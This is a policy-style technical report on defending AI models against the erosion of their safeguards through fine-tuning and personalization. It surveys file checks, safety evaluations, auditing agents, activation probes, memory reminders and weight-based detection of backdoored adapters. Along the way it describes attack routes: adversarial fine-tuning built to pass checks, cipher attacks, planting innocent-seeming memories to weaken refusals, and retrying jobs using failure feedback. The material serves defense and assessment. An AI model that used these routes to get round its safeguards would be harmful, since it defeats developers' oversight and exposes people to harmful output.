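Some people have legitimate reasons to want a model that refuses less. A security tester may need to exploit a flaw to show that it is real, but the model may refuse to help someone with an ordinary account. Developers have started to offer these people separate access so that they don't have to retrain a model or disguise their requests.

In August 2026, OpenAI divided its Daybreak program for approved security defenders into two tiers. OpenAI describes Daybreak Blue as a starting point for most defensive work, such as reviewing code and analyzing malware, with general-purpose models like GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red requires separate approval and gives access to purpose-trained models, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber, for tasks including exploit validation and penetration testing, which must be part of an explicitly authorized engagement.

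Anthropic has a similar Cyber Verification Program, available in preview on Google Cloud, that lets verified organizations use certain Claude models, including Opus 5, for approved cyber work. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs cover recent models, while the fine-tuning APIs at OpenAI and Amazon let customers train only older models from those two companies. Someone with a legitimate need and the right credentials therefore gets a better model by applying to a program than by fine-tuning.

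Microsoft lets any customer adjust how severe content must be before a filter acts, but customers need approval to turn filters partly or fully off. Only customers with a Microsoft account team, or those in an eligible program, can apply. Approval affects only the filters and leaves the model's trained refusals in place. An assessor should therefore find out whether an approved customer can also run a fine-tuned model without filters, since that could remove both layers of protection at once.

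A professional penetration tester could have applied to one of these programs instead of trying to weaken a model's safeguards, which makes some such attempts harder to excuse. This argument applies less to people in other fields. A toxicologist or a crime novelist may also run into unnecessary refusals, but a cyber program would not help them.

*PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general system, in which a developer relaxes refusals only in the fields a user is authorized to work in. The developer trains one small adapter for each field and keeps them all on its own servers. After checking a user's credentials, it loads the adapters for the approved fields. The user can send requests but can't see or change any weights.

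Unlike a per-user adapter, this design gives the user no control over the training. The user supplies credentials but no training data, so there is no history to manipulate. The developer also doesn't have to train a separate adapter for every combination of permissions. Ten fields have 1,023 possible combinations, but the developer trains only ten adapters and adds together the ones a user needs.

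The researchers tested the idea on small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the share of requests this model refused. The requests for the first three subjects were expert-level questions, and those for the last were a mixture of violent, hateful, illegal and other harmful requests.

| Field the developer allowed | Chemistry | Biology | Cyber | General harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
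| None | 96.4% | 93.3% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Chemistry | 7.2% | 75.2% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Biology | 87.7% | 10.1% | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| Cyber | 93.5% | 85.4% | 2.9% | 85.2% |

The adapters worked as intended in the allowed field, but they also made the model refuse less outside it. Allowing chemistry lowered refusals in biology by 18 percentage points. Allowing cyber raised the non-refusal rate on general harmful requests from 0.7% to 14.8%. Tan, Song and colleagues call the control precise, and it was much more precise than the main alternative they tested, which cut biology refusals to 46.1% when they allowed chemistry. A developer might still reject an adapter for chemists that noticeably lowers refusals in biology.

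The proposal also assumes that the user has already passed a credential check. Someone would have to decide which qualifications count, confirm that they are genuine, and withdraw access when a person changes jobs. The developer would also need to test the adapters in combination, because each may slightly weaken refusals outside its approved field, and these effects could add up when a user holds several permissions.

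## Where moderation sits on each route

A customer who fine-tunes a model has to get past the host's checks, which can happen when the customer uploads the file, during training, after training, or when someone uses the model. The developer of a personalization pipeline can run checks at similar points, but the data keeps changing, so the developer never has a final version to test.

### Checking the file

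The November 2025 version of Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes checks on training files for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. Before training starts, Microsoft checks the file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds any of these above a set severity level, the job fails, and the customer isn't charged and gets a message naming the categories. Customers can't change the severity level, and content filters they have configured elsewhere don't affect it.

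OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a test of the finished model but no check of the training file. OpenAI apparently checks files too, judging by customer complaints in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on the company's forum. One customer says OpenAI rejected a clean file as an "unsafe training file". Another says OpenAI blocked a dataset a month after accepting it. Nobody outside OpenAI can verify these accounts without the files, but they show that an honest customer whose file is wrongly rejected may not learn what to fix.

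A file check is good at finding openly harmful examples. It is much less useful against accidental damage to safeguards, because harmless data can cause that damage without containing anything a content filter would flag. Screening examples one at a time also has known limits against deliberate attempts, since a file can be harmful as a whole even if each example looks acceptable.

### Checks during and after training

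A host may have to test more than one version of a model. When a customer pauses a training job, Microsoft saves a version that the customer can use, but only after a safety evaluation. OpenAI also saves usable copies during training, and an assessor should ask whether each one gets the same test as the final model.

After training, Microsoft runs simulated conversations with the model and measures how often it produces harmful content in the same four categories. If the rate is too high, Microsoft blocks deployment, tells the customer which categories failed, and doesn't charge for the training.

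OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm instructions, sexual content involving minors, and advice on committing illicit acts. Each category has its own threshold, and OpenAI blocks deployment if too many answers fail. The customer can check the job's record to see which categories failed. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations, because its tests may not cover their use.

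Testing the finished model can catch accidental damage that a file check would miss. But it can miss harmful behavior on subjects outside its categories or in situations the test doesn't create. Microsoft's four categories don't include one for fraud or hacking, so an assessor should ask whether another check covers them.

Neither company's guide gives the thresholds or the number of test requests, which both affect how often a bad model passes. Suppose a category has 100 test requests and a model passes if it gives at most five harmful answers. A model that answers 8% of such requests harmfully on average would pass about 18% of the time. If a customer trained five such models, at least one would have about a 63% chance of passing. With 1,000 requests and a limit of 50, a single such model would pass less than 0.1% of the time.

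Telling customers which categories their data failed helps honest ones fix it, but it can also guide repeated attempts to pass. A host can keep naming the categories and have someone review an account after a set number of failed jobs.

Results can also change because the host changes its test. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a model failed even though an earlier model trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. A reply says that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from recurring. A record of a pass should therefore include the date and the version of the test.

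According to a job log in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, an internal error interrupted the safety evaluation after OpenAI's system had already created the model. The job failed after the third attempt, which is frustrating for the customer but much safer than releasing an untested model.

### Checks while the model is in use

The last opportunity to stop a harmful answer is when someone uses the model. Microsoft doesn't let customers download models fine-tuned for its serverless service, so every request goes through systems that Microsoft controls. Filters there can examine requests that no earlier test anticipated, if the host applies those filters to fine-tuned models.

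The filters have to check every request quickly, whereas a host can take an hour to examine a training job. That is enough time for a much more thorough investigation than either company describes.

### Auditing agents

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tests a way to use that time. The auditor is Claude Sonnet 4, a language model that can read the training data, question the original and fine-tuned models, and run tests on them. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the host blocks or reviews any job that scores above a chosen limit.

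The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI models with eight known attacks and five harmless datasets. They audited each resulting model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows the share of audits that detected an attack at three false-alarm rates. The false-alarm rate is the share of audits of harmless jobs that raised an alarm.

| What the auditor could use | Detection at 0% false alarms | At 1% | At 5% |
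|---|---|---|---|
| A standard set of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| The training data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The training data, both models, and a harmful-request test adapted to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All the main tools, including summaries of the whole dataset | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten audits using the data and both models, followed by a final audit | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

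The first row is the closest to an ordinary test of a finished model, and its detection rates are low. These rates probably understate how well such a test works in general, because the researchers chose attacks that had already passed existing checks. The auditor did better when it could use the training data to decide what to test. A host has both the data and the model, so it could do the same.

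The main result is 56.2% detection with a 1% false-alarm rate, but that rate represents one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. Avoiding that false alarm lowered detection with all the tools to 6.2%. The design with ten preliminary audits looks more dependable because it detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, but it needs about eleven times as many audits per job.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate would create a lot of work if attacks were rare. Suppose a host runs 100,000 jobs and 100 of them are attacks. At the headline rates, the auditor would flag about 56 attacks and 999 harmless jobs, so only about 5% of flags would be correct. The host could reasonably send the flagged jobs to a human reviewer, but automatically banning the customers would be hard to justify.

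Some of the false alarms had a real basis. For example, a model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful. The researchers counted this training job as harmless because nobody had intended an attack. A developer that also wants to catch accidental damage might find the warning useful.

Egler and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could still often evade their auditor. A newer model might audit better than Claude Sonnet 4, but attackers would also have better tools. The audits are most useful alongside the usual checks, especially where a host trains its most capable models for customers it knows little about.

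### Detecting harmful requests to a fine-tuned model

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) proposes a defense against attacks in which a fine-tuned model responds to harmful requests written in a cipher. The defense is a probe, a small classifier that runs while people use the model and estimates from the model's internal activity whether a request is harmful.

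The researchers trained the probe on several fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 70B and tested it on others. Its accuracy was 100% on the kinds of code included in its training and between 96.8% and 99.5% on three kinds that were not, so the abstract's figure of over 99% doesn't hold for every case.

On models fine-tuned for ordinary purposes, the probe classified 99.6% to 100% of requests correctly. The tests included both harmless and harmful requests, so the errors may include missed harmful requests as well as false alarms. The paper describes the probe's false alarms as "low to moderate." Even a 0.4% false-alarm rate would flag 4,000 of every million harmless requests, so a host might want a second check before blocking an answer.

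Having another language model examine the requests was less consistent, with accuracy on coded requests ranging from 45.8% to 100%. The fine-tuned model did better when asked to check its own inputs, with accuracy of at least 87.4%, but an attacker controls its training data and could train it to do this badly.

These results are relevant to whether OpenAI's activation classifiers would still work after fine-tuning. A classifier of this general kind can work on newly fine-tuned models if it was trained on a variety of fine-tuned models. But the researchers did not test it against someone deliberately trying to defeat it, and their result for a Llama model doesn't establish how OpenAI's classifiers perform.

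The probe's accuracy can't be compared directly with the auditor's 56.2%, because the probe classifies individual requests rather than whole jobs and the two studies used different attacks. A host could run the audit before deployment and the probe afterwards.

### Following a personalization signal

The conversation is the first thing to check in a personalization pipeline. Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers can examine a chat before any of it reaches memory, but everyday remarks like those that weakened refusals on PS-Bench contain nothing obvious to flag.

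The service can next apply moderation when it decides what to keep. Anthropic's documented limits on what Claude stores should exclude some harmful notes, but not an innocent fact that later makes a harmful request seem reasonable. For ChatGPT and Gemini, an assessor should ask what the equivalent rule is and whether it also applies to notes that users write or edit themselves.

A service could instead hold each new note until a separate model has checked it. If the service saves notes during a conversation, as Claude now does, a thorough check would delay each note unless the service let the model use it before the check was complete.

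When personalization uses stored memory, the memory goes straight to retrieval. Per-user adapters and personal reward models require training, so the developer can check the training data and test the result, much as it would with a fine-tuning job.

Feedback training is closer to an ordinary model release because the developer can screen the pooled feedback, train a new shared model, and withhold it until it passes a safety test. A regulator should ask OpenAI how it screens feedback before training.

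At retrieval, the service has both the user's request and the notes it is about to add, so it can check whether they are harmful in combination. This was impossible when it saved the notes. A classifier that examines only the user's latest message would miss the combination, so whether ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini check both together is again a question for their developers.

Finally, the service can check the answer. Anthropic's and OpenAI's general descriptions of their safeguards cover this stage. A filter here can work the same way whether a user has a thousand memories or none, which makes it easier to test than the earlier checks.

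### Two changes to how memory is used

Guo and colleagues tested a remedy applied at retrieval. Before answering, the system checks for memories that might make a harmful request seem legitimate. If it finds any, it keeps them in the context but adds a short reminder not to use personal information to justify unsafe requests.

The researchers tested this with GPT-4o-mini and three memory systems. To measure usefulness, they asked questions about past conversations and used F1 and BLEU-1 to score how closely the answers matched reference answers.

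| Memory system | Harmful-answer rate, before and after | F1, before and after | BLEU-1, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 28.7% → 19.6% | 44.2 → 44.9 | 35.6 → 37.6 |
| MemU | 28.5% → 19.4% | 34.7 → 34.1 | 28.2 → 27.5 |
| A-Mem | 29.7% → 24.1% | 30.0 → 24.4 | 24.4 → 15.3 |

With MemOS and MemU, the remedy greatly reduced harmful answers with almost no loss of usefulness. With A-Mem, it reduced them less and cut the BLEU-1 score by more than a third. A developer would need to test the remedy on its own memory system before adopting it.

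The first two systems ended up below GPT-4o-mini's 23.1% rate without memory, which could mean that the reminder makes the model more cautious in general. But if the appendix's lower baseline of 19.0% is right, the reminder only removed the effect of memory. The experiment should be repeated with the reminder but no memories, and with harmless requests to see whether the model refuses more of them.

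The remedy also depends on a model identifying the relevant memories. The researchers tested the remedy on ordinary conversations, and it might work less well if a user wrote notes specifically to weaken refusals.

Partitioned memory organizes notes by subject, such as health, work or finance, instead of giving the model one long list. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions on PersistBench, the benchmark from Pulipaka and colleagues. The most effective version started with eleven subjects and let a classifier add others.

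That version reduced failures from irrelevant memories by an average of 8.8 percentage points across seven models, from an average of 56.2%. Failures to use a relevant memory also fell, from 23.3% to 20.7%. A version with only the eleven fixed subjects reduced irrelevant-memory failures by 5.7 points but slightly increased failures to use relevant ones, to 24.4%.

Simply retrieving fewer memories had a much larger drawback. Including only memories sufficiently similar to the request reduced failures from irrelevant memories to 24.4%, but raised failures to use a relevant memory to 71.3%.

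Hannoon and colleagues did not measure refusals, and there is reason to doubt that partitioning would help much with them. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, harmful answers increased mainly when a memory matched the subject of the request. A partitioned system would still present that memory under the relevant heading. Partitioning also barely changed how often models flattered a user's stored beliefs, with failures falling from 96.5% to around 95%.

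### Training methods that protect refusals

A developer can also choose a training method that does less damage to refusals. This doesn't need the customer's cooperation, and it could work for per-user adapters too.

*RefusalGuard* starts by identifying directions in the original model's internal activity that are associated with refusing. It then penalizes training for changing the model along those directions:

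total loss = task loss + λ × (change along refusal directions)²

Here λ controls the strength of the protection. The model can still learn in other directions, but some useful changes may also involve the protected ones, so stronger protection can make the model worse at its task.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, combine two forms of protection. Before offering the model for fine-tuning, the developer trains it so that harmful examples have less effect on it. During the customer's job, the method gives each example a score:

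score = log [P(target answer | prompt) / P(standard refusal | prompt)]

A low score means the model assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to the answer in the training file. The method gives such examples less weight, so training relies mostly on examples where the model already assigns the answer a higher probability than a refusal.

The table compares each method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The *RefusalGuard* tests used ten harmful examples, while Nguyen and colleagues used training data in which 20% of the examples were harmful. The two papers measured harmful answers with different tests, so their rates can't be compared with each other.

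| Method, model and accuracy test | Harmful answers, ordinary → protected | Accuracy, ordinary → protected |
|---|---|---|
| RefusalGuard, Gemma-2-9B, math | 69.0% → 1.3% | 70.5% → 60.4% |
| RefusalGuard, Llama-3.1-8B, math | 70.5% → 0.9% | 76.0% → 67.0% |
| Antibody, Llama-2-7B, movie-review sentiment | 36.3% → 1.5% | 92.7% → 93.6% |
| Antibody, Llama-2-7B, news topics | 34.6% → 1.2% | 85.4% → 87.3% |
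| Antibody, Llama-2-7B, math | 23.9% → 1.2% | 10.9% → 15.1% |
| Antibody, Llama-2-7B, open-ended instructions | 39.5% → 24.2% | 61.4% → 58.1% |

*RefusalGuard* reports a loss of nine or ten percentage points in math accuracy and about six points on its two other accuracy tests. The paper calls this loss of usefulness modest, but a customer paying for a math model might disagree. These tests measured the model's general ability after training on harmful examples, not how well it learned a customer's task.

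Antibody did better on usefulness, improving accuracy on three of the four tasks. On the math task, accuracy improved even when the training file contained no harmful examples. That is encouraging for honest customers, whose models would otherwise lose accuracy to a protection they didn't need.

Its weakest result, on open-ended instructions, is the most relevant to personalization because these instructions resemble ordinary chat. The protected model still gave harmful answers to 24.2% of the test requests, and its accuracy fell by about three points. Lisa, an older method in the same comparison, gave harmful answers to 11.4%, at almost the same accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues ran this experiment only once and measured accuracy on 105 examples, so the small difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

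Both papers tested open-weight models, and neither trained a model on an individual user's history. Antibody's harmful examples and test requests also came from closely related datasets, so Antibody may be less effective against unfamiliar kinds of harm. A developer could reasonably try either method on per-user adapters but should still test the resulting models.

### Why personalization needs repeated checks

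The host of a fine-tuning API can refuse to start a job, and can withhold the finished model until it passes a test. The deployed model's weights don't change, so the test result stays relevant until the customer trains again or the host learns of a weakness that the test missed.

With stored memory, a safety test result may be out of date after the next conversation, because the user can pass the test with one set of notes and then add others. Replacing the underlying model also creates a new combination to test, even if the notes stay the same. A rule that requires a safety test before release would therefore cover the memory feature as tested, but not what each user later puts into it.

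Testing every per-user adapter is possible but expensive. At OpenAI's prices for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, 500 test requests of the size used earlier would cost $3.45, so testing a million users' adapters would cost about $3.45 million, slightly more than the estimated $3.2 million to train them. The developer could at least keep each user's previous adapter in service until the new one passed.

Testing a random sample of adapters would cost less. If one adapter in a thousand had lost most of its refusals, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 63% chance of including at least one. Sampling could reveal a general problem with the training method, but it would probably miss a particular user who was deliberately steering an adapter. The developer could also test adapters that had changed unusually quickly or whose users' requests had repeatedly triggered filters.

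For stored memory, the developer can test the whole system before release with simulated users, as Guo and colleagues did, and repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or how memory works. These tests give a good estimate for ordinary users, but they can't cover every set of notes a determined user might write, so the service also needs to check individual answers.

If a filter stops 90% of harmful answers, and personalization raises the model's harmful-answer rate from 10% to 30%, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer despite the filter rises from 1% to 3%. The filter makes the loss of refusals much less serious, but the user is still three times as likely to succeed on each attempt.

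Answer checks also matter for fine-tuned models, but they follow a check of the training file and a test of the finished model. Moderation of stored memory relies much more on answer checks, so an assessor should spend more time testing them on that route.

| Point in the process | Fine-tuning job | Personalization pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Data arrives | Microsoft checks the file in four categories; customers report that OpenAI also blocks files | Chat classifiers can examine the conversation but may have no reason to flag harmless personal facts |
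| The service stores data | The file check can cover everything the customer uploads | Anthropic restricts what Claude stores; ask other developers for their rules |
| The model changes | The host can use a training method that protects refusals | Stored memory leaves the weights unchanged; adapters could use the same protective methods, but need testing |
| Test before use | Microsoft tests four categories and OpenAI tests 13; both can block deployment | Possible for each adapter or new shared model; a test of stored memory may be out of date after the next note |
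| Notes join the request | Applies only if the customer adds a memory feature | A reminder reduced harmful answers by 5.5 to 9.1 percentage points in Guo and colleagues' tests; ask whether the service has a similar check |
| The model answers | Filters help if the host runs them on the fine-tuned model | Filters are the main remaining check on stored memory |

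## What the developer can see and undo

Some attempts to remove safeguards will get past the checks on either route, so the developer needs records to work out what happened and a way to reverse the change. A fine-tuning job leaves a short record of which customer ran it. Personalization leaves far more data, most of which looks like ordinary use.

### The record of a fine-tuning job

When a customer uploads a training file, OpenAI gives it an identifier and records its name, size and time of upload. The record of the fine-tuning job lists the customer's organization, the training file, the base model, the settings, the number of tokens trained on, and the start and finish times. The finished model gets its own name, which the customer has to include in every request. An investigator with a log of a harmful answer can therefore trace the answer to the model, the job and the file.

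OpenAI's sample record also includes the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. With the file, the settings and the seed, a developer could repeat the job and check whether the new copy behaves the same way. The sample record identifies an organization but no individual, so a developer would need other records, such as logins, to find the employee who started a job.

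The training file is the most useful of these records. The auditor built by Egler and colleagues detected 23.1% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate when it had the training data alone, but 1.4% when it could question the original and fine-tuned models but not see the data. Some attacked models gave harmful answers only to requests written in a particular way, which the data could reveal.

However, OpenAI keeps training files and job records only until the customer deletes them, and customers can set a file to expire automatically. A developer could instead keep each file for as long as any model trained on it remains in use. If that raised privacy concerns, the developer could keep only a digital fingerprint of the file, which would at least identify an exact copy uploaded from another account.

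Microsoft says it stores no training data from its safety evaluations and records only whether the model is deployable. An investigator could later learn that a model had passed, but not by what margin. The uploaded training file is kept separately in the customer's storage until the customer deletes it. Microsoft also says customers' training data is not available to OpenAI, even when they train OpenAI's models, so OpenAI can't search those files for an attack it has seen on its own service.

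### What personalization leaves behind

A personalization pipeline can leave behind conversations, ratings, notes and adapter weights. The conversations may cover many weeks, and the attempt to steer the model may be only a few remarks among hundreds on other subjects.

Developers can judge intent less easily from saved memories about a user than from a training file. A fine-tuning customer chose every example in order to change the model, so a file full of odd examples needs an explanation. But people tell an assistant about themselves for many reasons. The memories that weakened refusals in Guo and colleagues' tests were about things like hobbies and work, and a user who planted such facts would leave the same records as someone who mentioned them in passing.

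Developers have started to look for patterns across conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work, a pattern that stands out even though each request may look unremarkable.

ChatGPT can also carry warnings from one conversation to another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. This added context can make an apparently ordinary request look more dangerous. OpenAI says that turning memory off does not disable such safety uses.

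In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses rose by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the gains in percentage points could be large or small. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and an incorrect summary could make the model suspicious of an innocent user. OpenAI so far uses the summaries only for self-harm and harm to others, but it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

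Stored notes have a great advantage for an investigator because people can read them. Someone could read twenty notes in a few minutes and would notice an instruction to ignore the rules, whereas nobody can read the 4.19 million weights in one of the private adapters that Sui and colleagues tested.

Even if every note looks innocent, the developer can test what each one does. It can remove a note, send the same request several times, and see whether the model refuses more often. With twenty notes and ten attempts per version, this takes 210 requests, including ten with all the notes in place. If two notes have the same effect, removing only one may change nothing, so the developer should also remove notes in groups. To run the equivalent test on an adapter, the developer would have to train it again without the suspicious record.

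This test needs the exact text that the model received. ChatGPT's visible summary is incomplete, and so is the list of sources it may show below an answer. OpenAI also updates the newer kind of memory continually, so the notes an investigator sees today may differ from those the model used for an answer last month. A developer can avoid this problem by saving a copy of the notes with every answer it flags.

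### How long the records last

Retention rules determine how far back an investigation can go. The periods below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's pages on memory and its API, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers Claude's consumer plans. The companies may keep some records longer for legal or security reasons.

| Record | How long the company keeps it |
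|---|---|
| ChatGPT: saved chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT: temporary chat | Up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT: log of a deleted saved memory | Up to 30 days |
| Claude: saved chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| Claude: chat flagged for breaking the usage policy | Up to 2 years, and up to 7 years for the classifier's scores |
| Claude: feedback, such as a thumbs-up | 5 years |
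| OpenAI API: abuse monitoring logs | Up to 30 days by default |

If a ChatGPT user deletes a chat but keeps a memory saved from it, OpenAI may still have the memory months after losing the conversation that would explain it. Anthropic retains flagged chats for two years, but this helps only if a classifier recognized a problem, which is unlikely for a remark about someone's job. A developer could keep a brief record of when and how each memory originated for as long as the memory exists.

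Temporary chats can use existing memories but do not create or update any, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. An investigator who finds a harmful answer in a temporary chat may therefore have to look elsewhere in the account for the memories that led to it.

OpenAI lets customers of ChatGPT's enterprise, education and healthcare products control how long it retains their data. API customers can apply to have their prompts and answers excluded from abuse monitoring logs. A stricter arrangement, zero data retention, is available for ordinary chat requests but not for training files or job records. OpenAI could therefore have a customer's entire training file but no log of what people later asked the model.

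OpenAI can withdraw this exemption from a customer for particular models, after giving notice, if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It also offers some customers automated safety monitoring that preserves zero data retention.

Microsoft normally looks for signs of abuse and may then select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review, first by software and sometimes by people. For customers approved for modified monitoring, Microsoft does not store prompts and answers for this purpose or have people review them. Software may still check them as they occur, and severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension. With the customer's help, an assessor can check whether logging is off by looking for a "ContentLogging" value of "false" in the Azure settings.

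Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required that prompts and answers for its Mythos-class models be kept for 30 days, including on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms. Organizations that had zero data retention must accept this to use those models. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged the content, and a log records each access.

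The rule improves the record for the models whose misuse could do the most damage. It does not cover Claude 3 Haiku, so it does not improve the record for customers who fine-tune Claude on Amazon Bedrock.

### Personalization on the user's device

A developer may have no record if personalization happens on the user's phone. Geyko and colleagues showed that an iPhone can train a small model on its owner's data. The history, the adapter and the answers can all stay on the device if the phone also runs the model.

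What the developer can see depends on what leaves the phone. If an app stores notes locally but adds them to requests to a hosted model, the developer receives the notes with each request and can check them. If the phone trains an adapter and uploads it to a server, the developer can examine the weights but not the history they were trained on.

When everything stays on the phone, the developer has to build its controls into the app. The app could test each new adapter before loading it and filter the model's answers. A skilled user might remove those controls, but the same user could download an open-weight model and retrain it. Geyko and colleagues' model had only about three billion parameters, so a user would probably gain less from weakening its refusals than from weakening those of a developer's best hosted model.

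### Predicting harmful answers from adapter weights

An adapter's weights might show what kind of training produced them, even though nobody can read them as text. Paul (2026) tested this in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, using 38 adapters for one small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

Ten adapters were trained on answers that human raters preferred, as the healthy examples. Fourteen were trained on preference pairs with the labels reversed, so that eight favored the more harmful answer and six the less helpful one. Paul built ten more without ordinary training, by inserting directions from the model's internal activity into the adapter. The remaining four came from an earlier trial.

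For each adapter, Paul measured the size of the update, how it was spread over different directions, and how closely those directions matched those of the healthy adapters. A simple classifier then estimated whether the adapter had drifted from healthy behavior. Its accuracy is given as an AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen drifted adapter above a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

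The classifier achieved an AUC of 1.00, but on only 11 test adapters. All the healthy adapters had learned from demonstrations and none of the drifted ones had, so the classifier may have detected only the training method. A better test compared adapters that favored harmful answers with adapters that favored unhelpful ones, since both groups learned from preference pairs. The AUC was again 1.00, which is more convincing evidence that the weights reflect what the adapter learned, but this test set was even smaller.

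Paul then sent the models 330 harmful requests. The average harmful-answer rate was 11.2% for the healthy adapters, 26.6% for those trained to favor harmful answers, and 15.3% for those trained to favor unhelpful ones. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the drift score and the harmful-answer rate was 0.72.

That correlation mostly reflects the difference between the healthy and drifted groups. Both kinds of preference-trained adapter had drift scores near the maximum, although one kind gave far more harmful answers than the other. For a developer concerned only with harmful answers, many of the alerts for the unhelpful adapters would be false alarms. Among the adapters that favored harmful answers, those with larger updates gave more harmful answers, but this was an exploratory finding from eight adapters.

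The classifier failed on adapters built by a method absent from its training data. After training on healthy and preference-trained adapters, it gave every adapter built by the other method a lower drift score than every preference-trained one, for an AUC of 0.00. The low-scoring adapters included four designed to make the model flatter users, the only objective Paul held out completely.

The failure is less informative than it looks, because Paul's adapters built this way made the model's text incoherent and would have been useless to an attacker. But the paper reports no test of a new objective with a training method already in the classifier's training data. A developer would need that test most, since its own pipeline would use one such method while its users could train adapters for many different objectives.

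Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, had more success with a narrower problem. They looked for backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Their detector reduces each adapter to 20 numbers without running the model. Four of these measure how concentrated the update is in different parts of one layer:

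concentration = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

Here σ₁ to σᵣ are the strengths of the update along its r independent directions, strongest first. Strengths of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give a concentration of 0.7, while four equal strengths give 0.25. Backdoored adapters tended to be more concentrated, probably because a fixed response to a trigger is simple to learn.

The detector correctly classified all 100 test adapters for each of three small models, but the researchers assumed that attackers would not try to evade it. Someone who gradually weakens refusals isn't installing a fixed trigger, so their adapter may not have the same pattern. An innocent user with one strong habit, such as writing every reply in the same form, could have a highly concentrated adapter.

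### Scanning one adapter per user

Scanning every user's adapter would require modest computing. A million private adapters of the size Sui and colleagues tested would take up about 8.4 terabytes. If we assume, for illustration, that each scan takes one second, 100 processors could scan them all in under three hours.

Preparing the detector would take more work. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate one for each model, using 400 harmless adapters and 100 with backdoors. A developer would need harmless adapters, trained with its own method on real users' histories, and steered ones made by testers. It would probably have to build a new collection of both whenever it changed the base model. Paul also recommends a separate detector for each training method, plus a general check for unusual adapters.

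Showing that the false-alarm rate was low enough would be even harder. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested 50 harmless adapters per model and had no false alarms, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. At 6%, a million harmless adapters would produce 60,000 false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.01%, a developer would need to test about 30,000 harmless adapters without a false alarm.

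In an invented example, a service has one million adapters, 100 of which users have deliberately steered. A scan that detects 90% of the steered adapters and has a 1% false-alarm rate would correctly flag 90 adapters and wrongly flag 9,999, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct. The table shows how this result changes with the detector's accuracy. The second row uses the rates Egler and colleagues reported for their auditor, although they measured those rates on fine-tuning jobs.

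| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Steered adapters flagged | Other adapters flagged | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 56.2% | 1% | 56 | 9,999 | 0.6% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Manually reviewing every alert in the first row would take about 1,700 hours at ten minutes each, and reviewers would have to look through the private histories of 9,999 people who had not tried to steer anything. At the same false alarm rate, a fine-tuning service with 500 jobs to check would have about five false alarms, which one reviewer could handle easily.

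The developer could use the scan to decide which adapters to test further. Sending 500 harmful requests to each flagged adapter would cost about $35,000 at the GPT-4.1 prices used earlier, compared with $3.45 million for testing all one million adapters. Nobody would need to read a user's history at this stage. The test would also find some adapters that had lost refusals by accident, and the developer could withdraw those without deciding what the user intended.

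Banning a user needs stronger evidence, such as a series of blocked requests from the same account. Suppose 60% of the users who steered their adapters had such a series, compared with 0.5% of everyone else, and that within each group the blocked requests were independent of the scan result. Requiring both signals would leave 54 correct alerts and about 50 false ones. The developer would miss 46 of the 100 steered adapters but would have few enough alerts to investigate them properly.

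### Undoing the change

Reversing a change affects only future answers, so speed matters. Stored notes and per-user adapters are the easiest to remove.

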